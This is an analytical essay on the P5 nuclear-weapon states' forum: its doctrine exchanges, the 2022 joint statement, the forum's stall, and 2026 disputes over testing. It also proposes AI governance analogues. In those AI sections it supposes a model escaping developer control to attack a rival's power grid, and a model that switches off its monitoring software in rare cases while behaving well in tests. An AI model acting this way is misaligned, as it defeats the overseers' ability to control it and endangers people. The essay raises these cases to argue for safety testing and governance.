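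The exchanges also have a disappointing record on improving understanding, which defenders can say is their purpose, since nobody promised they would change doctrine. By that standard, the five should describe one another's policies more accurately over time. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, published nine years after the first exchange, asserted that Russia believed it could end a war on favourable terms by using nuclear weapons first. Analysts call this idea "escalate to de-escalate", and whether it is Russian policy remains in dispute. A 2019 US military manual then described nuclear use as a possible way to restore stability. The European Leadership Network interpreted this as a response to the supposed Russian doctrine. If the US reading of Russian policy was wrong, the exchanges had failed to correct an error that was now influencing US doctrine.

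More charitably, American officials may have understood the Russian account but not believed it. An exchange can help a government that has misunderstood a rival's policy, but is much less useful to one that thinks the rival is lying. That government needs evidence, such as missiles without warheads or advance notice of tests. China did notify some countries before it launched an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, a month after it became chair of the forum. Its white paper presented the notice as a voluntary confidence-building measure and did not connect it with the doctrine talks.

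### An exchange of AI response policies

The Japan Times (2022) reported that Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, proposed in January 2022 that the P5 process also discuss outer space, missile defence and "even AI". He was talking about strategic stability, so he probably had military systems in mind. But the format could also work for frontier AI, with governments explaining how they would interpret and respond to an AI-enabled attack or an AI system that is out of control.

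The danger of misreading is at least as great with AI as with nuclear alerts. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in one country and breaks into power companies' networks in a rival country. The victims would see a skilled attack from their rival's territory and might conclude that its government had ordered it. Some nuclear doctrines now allow a nuclear response to cyberattacks, so this mistake could be extremely dangerous.

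The five could adapt the King's College London idea and ask each government to answer the same questions in writing:

- What evidence would convince you that a government was behind an AI-enabled attack?
- How long would you wait for an explanation before you retaliated?
- If a system out of control on your territory were harming another country, whom would you tell, and would you accept help in shutting it down?
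- Who tests a model before release, for which dangers, and who can stop the release?

Governments would probably answer the questions about procedure and avoid the one about retaliation. A state that promised to respond less harshly to accidents would give its rivals a reason to disguise attacks as accidents. It might therefore prefer to stay ambiguous, as Britain does about its nuclear weapons. Even so, it would help to know in advance which office would take a call and what information it would need.

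The 2009 conference offers some guidance on sharing facts without giving away capability. In the second part of the leaked cable, also on Scoop, a British officer was willing to disclose the number and types of weapons but not their locations. British experts also described their work with Norway on inspecting warheads. They had concluded that the best instrument showed only whether an object met criteria agreed beforehand.

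A government could similarly confirm that a model had passed an agreed safety test without handing over the model, the questions or the score. However, the yes-or-no method protects less information in AI. An inspector who confirms that an object is a warhead learns little, because everyone knows that the inspected state has warheads. But if a government reports that its new model failed a safety test because it could help design pathogens, it reveals a capability its rivals may not have known about.

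Sharing how testing works is safer than sharing what it finds. Governments could disclose which dangers they test for, whether the testers are independent of the developer, whether they finish before the developer's own staff start using the model, and what happens when a model fails. They could withhold the scores, the dangerous test questions, the methods for drawing out hidden abilities and any unrepaired weaknesses in the safeguards. A similar approach is possible with nuclear "fail-safe" reviews, in which a state examines its own protections against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. A state can announce such a review and explain its method without listing the flaws it found. Participants in a dialogue with China organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wanted to use the P5 process to promote these reviews, according to NTI (2025).

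Exchanges about AI testing, on which the United States and China have plans of their own, would be easier to verify than exchanges about doctrine. Nobody can check a promise about nuclear use before a war, but any of the five governments can test a released model and compare the results with what another government told them. For models that developers keep for their own use, the other governments would have to rely on what they were told.

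## The January 2022 joint statement on preventing nuclear war

After the doctrine exchanges, the five governments still had different policies on when they would use nuclear weapons, but on 3 January 2022 their leaders published a shared position on nuclear war. The joint statement by the leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States is five paragraphs long, and its best-known line is that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In an interview reproduced in CGTN's *Transcript* (2022), Fu Cong, then China's head of arms control, said the five leaders had never before issued a joint statement on nuclear weapons. Their last joint statement on any subject dated from 2000.

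### The text, clause by clause

The leaders began by saying that avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states and reducing strategic risks were their "foremost responsibilities". If "nuclear-weapon states" has its treaty meaning here, the first responsibility covers only war among the five. It does not cover an attack by one of them on a country without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine.

The next sentence, the main one, combines a factual judgement that nobody would win a nuclear war with a rule that one must never be fought. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, saw an evident contradiction between this rule and the policies of the four states that reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first. Gittings (2022) went further in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, arguing that if a nuclear war must never be fought, a threat to fight one is either a bluff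 or a real threat to do what must never be done. Supporters of deterrence would reply that a government makes the threat so that it never has to carry it out. That is a fair answer as long as deterrence works, but the leaders did not indicate what a government should do if it failed.

The leaders then said that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression ...". Kimball (2022), in *On Nuclear Weapons, Actions Belie Reassuring Words*, objected that such broad wording could justify using nuclear weapons against many threats, including non-nuclear ones. Because "aggression" can include non-nuclear attacks, all five states could sign without changing their doctrines.

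On disarmament, the leaders promised to comply with existing arms control agreements and quoted Article VI. Gittings noticed that they included the duty to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, which their foreign ministers had left out in March 2020. The communiqué of the Paris conference, issued a month before the leaders' statement and reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, had also left it out. Restoring it was a small gain for the non-nuclear-weapon states, although the treaty already bound the five to it and the leaders added no date or first step.

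The line on targeting comes closest to describing how the weapons are kept. In it, the leaders repeated earlier assurances that they did not target their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state. China pushed for this line, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2022), and Fu presented it as a concrete safeguard against accidental launch. The assurance is weaker than it sounds, because crews could re-enter targets in a crisis and the leaders offered no way for anyone else to check whether the weapons were targeted. In the same paragraph, each state undertook to strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use, but not to tell the others what those measures were.

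Finally, the leaders said they would keep seeking diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontations and to prevent an arms race "that would benefit none and endanger all". SIPRI remarked that the five states were already in an arms race. DW's *China* (2022) reported that Fu said the day after the statement that China would continue to modernise its arsenal. Britain had announced in 2021 that it would raise its warhead ceiling.

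The statement contains no new limits on weapons, no verification and no date for a follow-up meeting. It also lacks the mutual promise of no first use that China wanted. Fu was still asking the other four for this promise at his press briefing the next day, according to CGTN's *China hopes P5 commits to mutual no first use of nuclear weapons* (2022). The leaders also did not promise to refrain from threatening anyone with nuclear weapons, and Russia made such threats within two months.

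### Reagan, Gorbachev and the 1985 sentence

The main sentence of the 2022 statement comes from the joint statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued at Geneva on 21 November 1985. The earlier statement (Reagan Library 1985) is much longer and covers far more.

| Subject | Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 | The five leaders, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| War between the parties | Important to prevent any war, "whether nuclear or conventional" | Avoiding war is a foremost responsibility |
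| Military superiority | Neither side will seek it | Not mentioned |
| Cuts in weapons | Early progress sought on the principle of 50% cuts in nuclear arms | Article VI quoted, with no figures |
| Verification | Negotiators to agree on effective measures | Not mentioned |
| Reducing the risk of war | Experts to study joint risk reduction centres | Each state to strengthen its own safeguards |
| Next step | Each leader to visit the other's country | "Constructive dialogue", with no date |

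The sentence was useful to Gorbachev at home. After returning to Moscow, he stressed it repeatedly and played down the quarrel over Reagan's missile defence programme, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Reagan told Americans that he had won by refusing to give up the programme.

The European Leadership Network's *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?* credits the 1985 statement with paving the way for the treaties that later cut American and Soviet arsenals. The formula itself probably deserves less credit, because the two governments had already agreed in January 1985 to negotiate on nuclear and space weapons. At Geneva, their leaders gave political backing to talks that were already under way. In January 2022, the five had no joint arms negotiations for their leaders to back.

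### How the five came to agree

Presidents Biden and Putin revived the sentence at their Geneva summit in June 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping repeated it later that month. Britain and France held back. The European Leadership Network reported that they had argued in private both that the principle was already implicit in their policies, so repeating it would change nothing, and that repeating it would bring pressure for new policies they did not want. They were also reportedly considering a longer version with more caveats, and the final text does surround the sentence with qualifications.

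Fu told CGTN that the statement took at least two years of work. He said China proposed the idea, Russia was very positive, and the Trump administration showed no interest. By his account, the United States agreed after Biden took office, and Britain and France came last. *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), by the Russian research institute PIR Center, instead cites the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman as saying that Russia initiated the statement. China and Russia evidently both thought it was worth taking credit for. When a reporter raised Russia's claim at the U.S. State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2022) on 4 January, the spokesman, Ned Price, would not discuss the diplomacy behind the text.

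France was coordinating the forum at the time. Hwang (2022), in *Déclaration de la France en tant que coordinatrice du format P5*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the Paris meeting of December 2021 had completed several other joint texts for the coming Review Conference, including a working paper on strategic risk reduction. The meeting had also produced the forum's first joint communiqué in many years, which does not contain the 1985 sentence. Either the five agreed on the wording during December or they were saving it for their leaders.

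The five released the statement on 3 January, the day before the Review Conference had been due to open, even though the pandemic had forced another postponement. SIPRI thought one motive was to placate non-nuclear-weapon states, which were increasingly frustrated by the lack of disarmament. Gittings suspected the five also wanted to counter the appeal of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which had come into force a year earlier and which all five oppose.

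The New Agenda Coalition, part of the statement's intended audience, called the sentence an important signal but said the five must now act on it. It also criticised their plans to modernise their weapons.

### The invasion and the appeals to the statement

At the briefing where he called the statement "extraordinary", Price also warned Russia of massive consequences if it attacked Ukraine again. On 25 January, Hwang read the full statement aloud in Geneva, speaking for France as the forum's coordinator. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February. That weekend, Putin put Russia's strategic nuclear forces on high alert, and he later repeated the threat as a warning to NATO, according to The Independent's *Russia says world’s five nuclear powers are ‘on brink of armed conflict’*.

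American officials saw no preparations to carry out Russia's nuclear threats. The Arms Control Association reported that in late August the State Department still had no indication that Russia intended to use nuclear weapons, and no reason to change the American alert level. Russia seems to have made the threats to keep other countries out of the war.

The postponed Review Conference opened on 1 August 2022. Three days earlier, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, had reaffirmed the January statement and rejected nuclear rhetoric intended for "military coercion, intimidation or blackmail". The UK Government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), issued on the opening day, called on Russia to recommit to the January statement "in words and deeds". Putin's message to the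 conference that day repeated the January statement's line that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The next day, Russia denied that it had threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The three Western governments condemned nuclear threats made for coercion but kept the January wording that their own weapons served to deter aggression. Many non-nuclear-weapon states, including Austria, Costa Rica and Ireland, rejected this distinction and wanted the conference to treat all nuclear threats as contrary to international law. As a compromise, the final draft would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from "any inflammatory rhetoric" about using nuclear weapons, which might have become the first agreed rule to come out of the dispute. The compromise was never adopted because Russia blocked the document over its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which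 Russian troops had seized.

On 2 November 2022, Russia's foreign ministry said that it "fully" reaffirmed the January statement, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The ministry also repeated the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including a conventional attack that endangered the existence of the state. According to the Arms Control Association, news broke the same day of a US intelligence assessment about Russian discussions of nuclear use, and US officials disagreed over how to interpret it.

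Interest in the statement continued after that autumn. In December 2023, Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) described a meeting in Geneva of non-government experts from all five countries. The organisers recognised the joint statement's significance and called for similar declarations, including one to strengthen the moratorium on nuclear testing. According to Arms Control Today, France's plans for its turn as chair in 2026 concerned measures the leaders had left out of the statement, such as a halt to producing fissile material for weapons. Only three of the five leaders issued the Shenzhen declaration of November 2026, which promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

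### Was the statement empty?

Kimball considered the statement woefully inadequate, and as a restraint on weapons it is hard to disagree with him. Some of the best evidence comes from the three Western governments' own July 2022 paper on how they were implementing it. Most of the entries describe things they were already doing. For example, they "continue to" give security assurances and "maintain" their test moratoriums. One entry pointed to something new, a readiness to work on secure communication channels among the five capitals, but in April 2026 there was still no line connecting all five. Russia widened the conditions for nuclear use in its 2024 doctrine.

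But the British and French hesitation suggests that the words had some force. Governments rarely resist a sentence for fear of the pressure it will bring unless they expect somebody to use it against them. Internal records could settle the matter. If planners in the five capitals set alert levels, exercises and warhead numbers without ever mentioning the statement, it had no practical force, which is what matters most. A memo giving the statement as a reason for cancelling an exercise or softening a threat would be evidence that it did.

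The statement did, to some extent, set a standard for condemning threats. Western governments could have condemned Russia under the UN Charter anyway, and they did cite it, but the January text also let them hold Putin to words he had endorsed weeks before the invasion. Russia denied the charge and reaffirmed the text rather than repudiate it. Its officials may have thought that open repudiation would harm Russia. Or they may have found reaffirmation useful because they could do it without giving anything up, while repeating their existing doctrine word for word.

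We would need evidence that Russia gave something up to stay consistent with the statement to tell these explanations apart. It would also help to know whether governments outside the Western alliance cited the statement when they pressured Moscow. The fact that Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine proves little either way, because military risk and fear of retaliation could explain it on their own. The statement is a weak standard if governments apply it only to their enemies. It would be much stronger if China publicly held Russia to it, or if Britain and France one day did the same to the United States.

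The five states may have agreed on the statement's wording without agreeing on a principle. China hoped to build on the text towards no first use, which the other four reject. The PIR Center connected the closing phrase about acknowledging "each other's security interests and concerns" with the talks that Russia was about to hold on its demands for security guarantees. The United States is unlikely to have signed the phrase as a concession on those demands. These differences cast doubt on even a more modest reading of the statement, as proof that the five can agree on a principle while agreeing on nothing else. "Nothing else" is also an exaggeration for January 2022, when they had just finished a glossary and a paper on risk reduction.

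A simple test would be to give the five governments the same list of cases and ask which ones the principle forbids. For example, may a state warn that it will use nuclear weapons if others interfere in its conventional war, or raise its alert level to discourage arms deliveries? If the answers differed as sharply as the speeches did in August 2022, the governments had agreed only on wording. The available record supports that conclusion. It also supports a limited version of the view that the statement set a standard, since the statement gave governments a shared text to argue over and made some threats more embarrassing, although it did not prevent them.

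### A one-sentence pledge on AI

The nearest equivalent for frontier AI would keep the structure of the 1985 sentence, with a factual judgement followed by a rule:

*No country would gain from an AI system that humans cannot control, and none of us will build one or let a company build one.*

The five could probably sign this, but it would be harder to keep than the nuclear pledge, partly because of its first half. A government that believes nobody would win a nuclear war can see its own restraint as self-interest. With AI, each government may believe that its own developers will stay in control and that the danger comes from careless rivals. It could then sign the pledge in good faith and still speed up its own programme, reasoning that the safest outcome is for the most responsible country to develop advanced AI first.

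The word "control" causes more difficulty. A nuclear war would be unmistakable, while control over an AI system is a matter of degree and depends on the circumstances. For example, a model might obey its operators in nearly every trial but switch off its monitoring software once in ten thousand. One government's engineers might call this a fault to repair, while another's might say that humans cannot control the system. Good behaviour in tests would not settle the question either, because the model might act differently in conditions the testers had not anticipated. A state could therefore break the pledge without knowing it until the system had done serious harm. A rival that suspected a breach earlier would have no agreed test to prove it.

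Private companies complicate the pledge further. Nuclear weapons belong to governments, so a leader can keep the 2022 pledge by not giving an order. To keep the AI pledge, a government would have to know what companies are training, be able to judge whether it is safe and have the legal power to stop it. The official who signs may lack all three. A company might have its headquarters in one country and its data centres in another, so it could be unclear which government had to act. If a company published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, no government could recall the copies.

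A joint statement on frontier AI would also need to mention military projects explicitly. Otherwise governments would be tempted to exempt systems built for "defensive purposes", a phrase that let all five states keep their nuclear doctrines in 2022.

A second sentence could fix some of this by requiring each government to publish, within a year, the test of control it uses and the name of the office that can order a company to stop. Even if the other governments thought the test too easy, they could ask whether that government had applied it to a particular model, and they would learn something from a refusal to answer.

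## Why the nuclear forum stalled

The P5 process has not held a senior-level conference since Russia invaded Ukraine, seven weeks after the five leaders published their statement on nuclear war. Although the invasion is the obvious explanation for the decline, the five had already stopped holding conferences once, in 2017 and 2018, and several of their projects had stalled even earlier.

### From the 2017 pause to New York in 2026

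At their Washington conference in September 2016, the five still agreed on a good deal. They reaffirmed their moratoriums on nuclear testing, pressed for ratification of the test-ban treaty and criticised the campaign to ban nuclear weapons, as Tabirian (2016) reported in *P5 States Push for CTBT Ratification, Denounce Nuke Ban Efforts*.

France then did not host the conference it had announced for 2017, and Russia, next in the old rotation, did not call one in 2018. The European Leadership Network blamed worsening relations and perhaps a lack of interest among senior policymakers, but said the reasons were unclear. The principals, officials at the level of under secretary or deputy foreign minister, still met in Geneva on 28 April 2018, during a preparatory meeting for the next Review Conference.

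China took over as coordinator in July 2018 and made the forum busier. By December it had called two rounds of talks among ambassadors in Geneva, as well as a meeting of delegation heads and a session on doctrine in New York. At the Beijing conference in January 2019, the five states adopted their standing agenda of five items, which was also their first formal work plan.

A year later the five states considered a more ambitious step, a summit of their leaders. France and Russia backed it in January 2020, and all five governments had expressed support by July, but it never took place. President Trump wanted the summit to concentrate on arms control among the United States, Russia and China, an idea Beijing had repeatedly rejected, and the pandemic made it hard to meet in person.

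The principals last met in December 2021. Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* that officials two ranks lower took over after Russia invaded Ukraine. They met less often and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. Russia convened them in Riyadh in February 2024 and in Geneva that July. China convened experts in Dubai in December 2024 to discuss doctrine, and Britain convened two meetings between September and December 2025. In the week of 5 October 2026, the five states consulted in New York without publicising it.

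Countryman reports that some participants say the discussions at this lower level are often more substantive than those among principals. That is plausible, since meetings attended by deputy ministers tend to involve prepared speeches and disputes over the communiqué. But lower-ranking officials can promise very little on their own authority.

### Three Review Conferences without an agreed document

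The *Editorial Preface* (2026) to the NPT Briefing Book points out that the 2010 action plan is still the last substantive document on which the NPT's members have agreed. The next three Review Conferences failed over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

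In 2026 the main dispute was between the United States and Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a line stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused. It also objected that the final draft dropped an earlier draft's condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Diplomats had cut the text from 13 pages to eight in search of agreement. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

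None of these conferences collapsed because the five disagreed with one another about cutting their arsenals. The failures still damaged the P5 process, because the five have received no new tasks or reporting deadlines since the 2010 plan. The 2026 draft would have set aside time at the next Review Conference for members to question the nuclear-weapon states in person about their national reports, but the draft failed. The next preparatory meeting is not until 2028, and the next Review Conference is due in 2031.

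### The war in Ukraine

The war explains the drop in rank well. Western governments adopted a policy of "no business as usual" with Russia, and Moscow also resisted senior contacts. In April 2026 Sahil Shah wrote for the European Leadership Network that Britain, which then chaired the process, had been cautious about widening the agenda or inviting more senior officials. A Western minister who sent a deputy to meet the Russians risked suggesting that relations were returning to normal, while meetings of lower-ranking officials attracted less attention.

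However, the pause of 2017 and 2018 came four years before the full-scale invasion. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 does not readily explain the pause either, because the five held conferences afterwards, in April 2014, February 2015 and September 2016. China also restarted the forum while relations were still poor. In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. The European Leadership Network counted the attack, with the annexation, as part of a new post-Cold War low among the five. China took over as coordinator four months after the attack and had organised a conference by January 2019.

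Much of the forum's work had also stalled over disagreements unrelated to Ukraine. The five had promised in 2009 to look at cooperation on nuclear accidents, but China and Russia came to regard the subject as futile, arguing that their own weapons and procedures were safe. Joint research on verification failed partly because Russia thought working on it with non-nuclear-weapon states might break the NPT's ban on transferring weapons technology. Russian officials also argued that existing moratoriums made a treaty against producing fissile material obsolete, although China had not declared a moratorium.

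The agenda item on Southeast Asia had run into trouble even earlier. Under a protocol to the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, the five would promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. The United States was ready to sign in 2012, but Russia then announced, according to the European Leadership Network, that it would not consider itself bound if it decided that a member had let in foreign ships or aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. This was directed at the United States, which does not disclose whether its ships carry them. Singapore wanted American forces to keep their access to the region and refused to open the protocol for signature until the parties had resolved the reservations. Relations were comparatively good at the time, two years before Russia annexed Crimea.

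### Unequal arsenals

China has long argued that it should stay out of arms talks because its arsenal is far behind those of the United States and Russia, according to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 operational warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026).

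Beijing therefore wants the largest arsenals cut first. At the 2026 Review Conference, its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, called the American proposal for multilateral talks an attempt to shift responsibility onto others and said China had "no interest" in it. In October, Ambassador Li Chijiang told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal should reduce it drastically, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

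The governments' conditions for new talks are each defensible, but together they keep talks from starting. The United States wants China included, and China expects the United States to make deep cuts first. When the first Trump administration pressed for three-way negotiations in 2020, Russia insisted that Britain and France take part as well. Countryman suggested that the five discuss a sequence in which a successful Russian-American negotiation would lead to one among all five. They would still have to agree on how far Russia and the United States should cut before the others joined.

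China also has a military reason for caution. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in *Remarks at a Joint Briefing at the UNGA First Committee* that China worries about a first strike and values opacity. If an enemy cannot be sure how many missiles China has, or where they are, it cannot be confident of destroying them all. Revealing its numbers could therefore weaken China's security more than similar disclosure would weaken that of the United States, which has far more weapons that would survive an attack.

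China's argument is getting weaker as its arsenal grows, especially if one counts launchers instead of warheads. In another Arms Control Association article, Kimball counts fewer than 800 strategic launchers each for the United States and Russia and about 550 for China, which is more than two-thirds of either country's total.

The gap in warhead numbers explains why the five do not negotiate limits, but it explains the forum's decline poorly. The gap was wider between 2011 and 2014, when the forum was most productive. It became a greater obstacle from 2019, when Trump began asking for three-way arms control. It also does not explain why the five have no shared crisis line, since China could join one without revealing any of its warheads.

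China has agreed to at least one three-way arrangement. At Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi agreed with Trump and Putin to a dialogue that would also cover preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). But the three leaders announced no arms control talks and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. China seems to object more to limits on its forces than to talking with the other two.

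### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in more than fifty years, the two largest arsenals had no agreed limits, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Putin proposed in 2025 that both sides keep to the treaty's central limits while they discussed a successor. Trump never responded, Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026).

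The P5 process lost useful material when New START expired. Russian and American briefings on the treaty had shown China, France and the United Kingdom that rivals could inspect each other's forces without giving away their secrets.

It also led Washington to expect more of the forum. In February 2026 American officials met the Russians and then the Chinese in Geneva, and described the talks as a "logical" step towards a dialogue among the five, according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. Shah was sceptical because Washington had no clear route to such talks and its approach put off formal limits with Russia indefinitely. He warned that treating a consultative forum as a place to negotiate might undermine the practical work it could do.

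The expiry cannot have caused the stall, which was already years old. The growth of arsenals began earlier, and its role in the stall is harder to assess. China's build-up is accelerating, and France has announced an expansion of its own programme. A government that is adding weapons has a reason to avoid questions about them. But if that explained the stall, the doctrine discussions would be expected to end first, and they are among the few that have continued.

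### Consensus, low rank and no deadlines

Officials have defended the forum's loose structure. One told the European Leadership Network that it had to be "organic" so that the five could adjust quickly to events. Some of the five may also fear that informal talks will lead to commitments, and a more formal body might have driven them away.

The disadvantages of not having even a small secretariat to keep notes became clear when meetings stopped. In 2019 the European Leadership Network reported asking officials how their governments had differed over the terms that the glossary group could not define. The officials said these differences were the most interesting part of the work, but none could give an example. One explained that it had been too long since the last meeting.

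The consensus rule also gives reluctant governments many ways to delay. Countryman, who favours consensus on substance, writes that disputes over dates, venues, agendas and rank have long been an excuse for avoiding fuller engagement. He wanted Britain to schedule nine or ten meetings during its year as chair, let nobody veto a topic and invite the principals to the final session. Britain made a respectable start, with two meetings in its first four months, but remained cautious about inviting more senior officials. Even when a chair invites them, the other four governments decide whom to send.

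Weak design alone cannot explain the decline, because the forum was designed no better in its productive years. It had the action plan's 2014 deadline then, and nobody has set another since. The design faults would be the easiest to correct, and a new channel on AI could begin with a small staff and fixed meeting dates.

### Unwillingness to disarm

At the 2026 Review Conference, the five quarrelled in public about arsenals and testing but still cooperated against disarmament commitments. Flatoff and Kimball reported that the delegations "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the draft. According to Chatham House, the five forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently.

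The final draft would have committed the five to a "constructive dialogue" based on mutual respect and on acknowledging one another's security interests, wording that closely resembles their leaders' 2022 statement. The drafters added only that such engagement "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

The five nuclear-weapon states usually argue that disarmament depends on security conditions. At a P5 conference, Vladimir Leontyev of Russia's foreign ministry said that conditions did not favour further progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *P5 leaders discuss nuclear challenges, emphasize commitment to NPT*. He cited American missile defences, the test ban treaty's failure to enter into force and growing imbalances in conventional weapons. New START was still working at the time, and he could point to Russian cuts under it. Campaigners dismiss such explanations.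 Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* describes them as justifications for refusing to comply with a legal obligation.

Leontyev's argument has some merit, since Washington and Moscow agreed on cuts in 2010, when they were on better terms. But it does not explain why the five states were reluctant to take steps that would not weaken them militarily. Even in the good years, they made little progress on accident response and left figures out of the common reporting form, although they could have done better on both without waiting for a safer world. They seem reluctant to accept almost any new obligation, not just disarmament.

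### The complaint that the forum shields its members

Many non-nuclear-weapon states suspect that the P5 process helps the five avoid their obligations. Lord Browne, who had proposed the process, came to share some of their disappointment. He said of its founders in a 2014 speech that "we, inadvertently, created a cartel". An official from the New Agenda Coalition told the European Leadership Network that the five "simply haven't done enough" and wanted other states to have some leverage over what the five discussed. A diplomat from a group that includes several American allies asked for something similar, arguing that the five had a special responsibility because they kept weapons that the treaty's other members had renounced.

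The forum could shield the five in two ways. They can report their meetings as progress under Article VI when they have no disarmament to report, and they can use the meetings to agree on a common position before they face the other treaty members. They clearly coordinated before the Oslo conference of 2013 and during the 2026 Review Conference, but it is less clear that they needed the P5 process to do so. At the Review Conference, their delegations were working in the same building in New York and could have weakened the draft together without a standing forum.

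Officials reply that the talks are valuable in themselves. One told the European Leadership Network that continuing them in such a hostile climate was "a tremendous achievement" and that other states should not burden the forum with too many responsibilities. That argument was convenient in 2020, but the war in Ukraine has made it more persuasive. By March 2025, Countryman wrote, the P5 meetings had been the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts since the invasion. According to Kimball, American officials say they have also used the margins of the meetings for quiet bilateral discussions of Chinese force levels and nuclear testing.

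The complaint about secrecy is also somewhat unfair. The five began giving briefings in 2015 at the request of a group of twelve non-nuclear-weapon states. "If you don't ask, you don't get", one of their officials said. An official also said that a member of the New Agenda Coalition had postponed a meeting with Britain three times.

The five states should keep talking, as the officials argue, but their critics are right that the talks do not amount to disarmament. The forum would probably meet less suspicion if the five presented it as a precaution against war and stopped counting it as progress under Article VI.

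### The 2026 dispute over nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. The five interpret this as a "zero-yield" standard, which bars any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty has not entered into force because it lacks ratification from nine of the states it requires, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified it but later withdrew its ratification.

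A worldwide monitoring system already operates under the treaty, but short-notice inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Inspections matter most for very small explosions, which the sensors could miss. Even when the sensors record something, analysts may be unable to tell whether it was a nuclear test, a chemical explosion or a minor earthquake.

In 2019 the United States accused Russia of violating the test ban. In late 2025 both countries threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they denied, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. In early 2026 Washington alleged that China had carried out a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), described the data from the test ban's monitoring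 system and other civilian seismic networks as inconclusive.

The United States took the dispute to the Review Conference. On 29 April Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said his government had given Russia, China and the P5 detailed proposals on matters including testing. Diplomats could not confirm that any written proposal existed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

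On 1 May France, Britain and the United States put forward a joint proposal on testing. A week later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, an American delegate objected to the paragraphs on the test ban treaty in the conference's draft. The delegate wanted it to call for better detection of tests "of any yield" and to focus less on bringing the treaty into force. In a joint statement on 21 May, the three Western governments endorsed confidence-building measures for monitoring tests, so that all the nuclear-weapon states would keep to the zero-yield standard. Supporters of the treaty defeated the American attempt to remove the language backing it, but the language was lost when the conference failed.

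The idea behind the Western statement was sound. Even if instruments cannot show what happened at a test site, visitors with their own equipment might at least reassure one another about what happens there now. Such visits could not prove what China did in 2020, but they could make a hidden programme harder to continue. The Arms Control Association and other groups recommended confidence-building measures at test sites in 2005, but some governments called the idea premature at the time.

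Washington made Chinese agreement less likely by asking China for greater openness while accusing it of cheating. It was also opposing language in support of the test-ban treaty, which would provide international inspectors. Neither country has ratified the treaty, so China shares the blame for the inspectors' absence. Sun answered that China supported the treaty and honoured its moratorium on testing, and he urged "those concerned" to recognise the grave consequences of resuming tests.

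The United States kept up the effort in the autumn. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by 6 October it was pushing for reciprocal nuclear site visits with China. On 8 October, in the same week that the five states held their consultation in New York, the United States gave a confrontational presentation on testing. On 16 October, Li told the UN committee that governments must honour their commitments to the moratorium.

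Kimball had written that month that talks on such subjects could be very useful if governments used them to bridge differences and not "to score points". The European Leadership Network had given similar advice in 2020, urging the five to avoid airing allegations and work on practical proposals. This advice is hard to follow for a government that sincerely believes another is cheating. But a closed forum should be a good place to raise such a charge, because the accused government can explain itself, or quietly stop, without a public defeat. Once the charge is public, an offer of visits from the accused can look like an admission that there was something to inspect.

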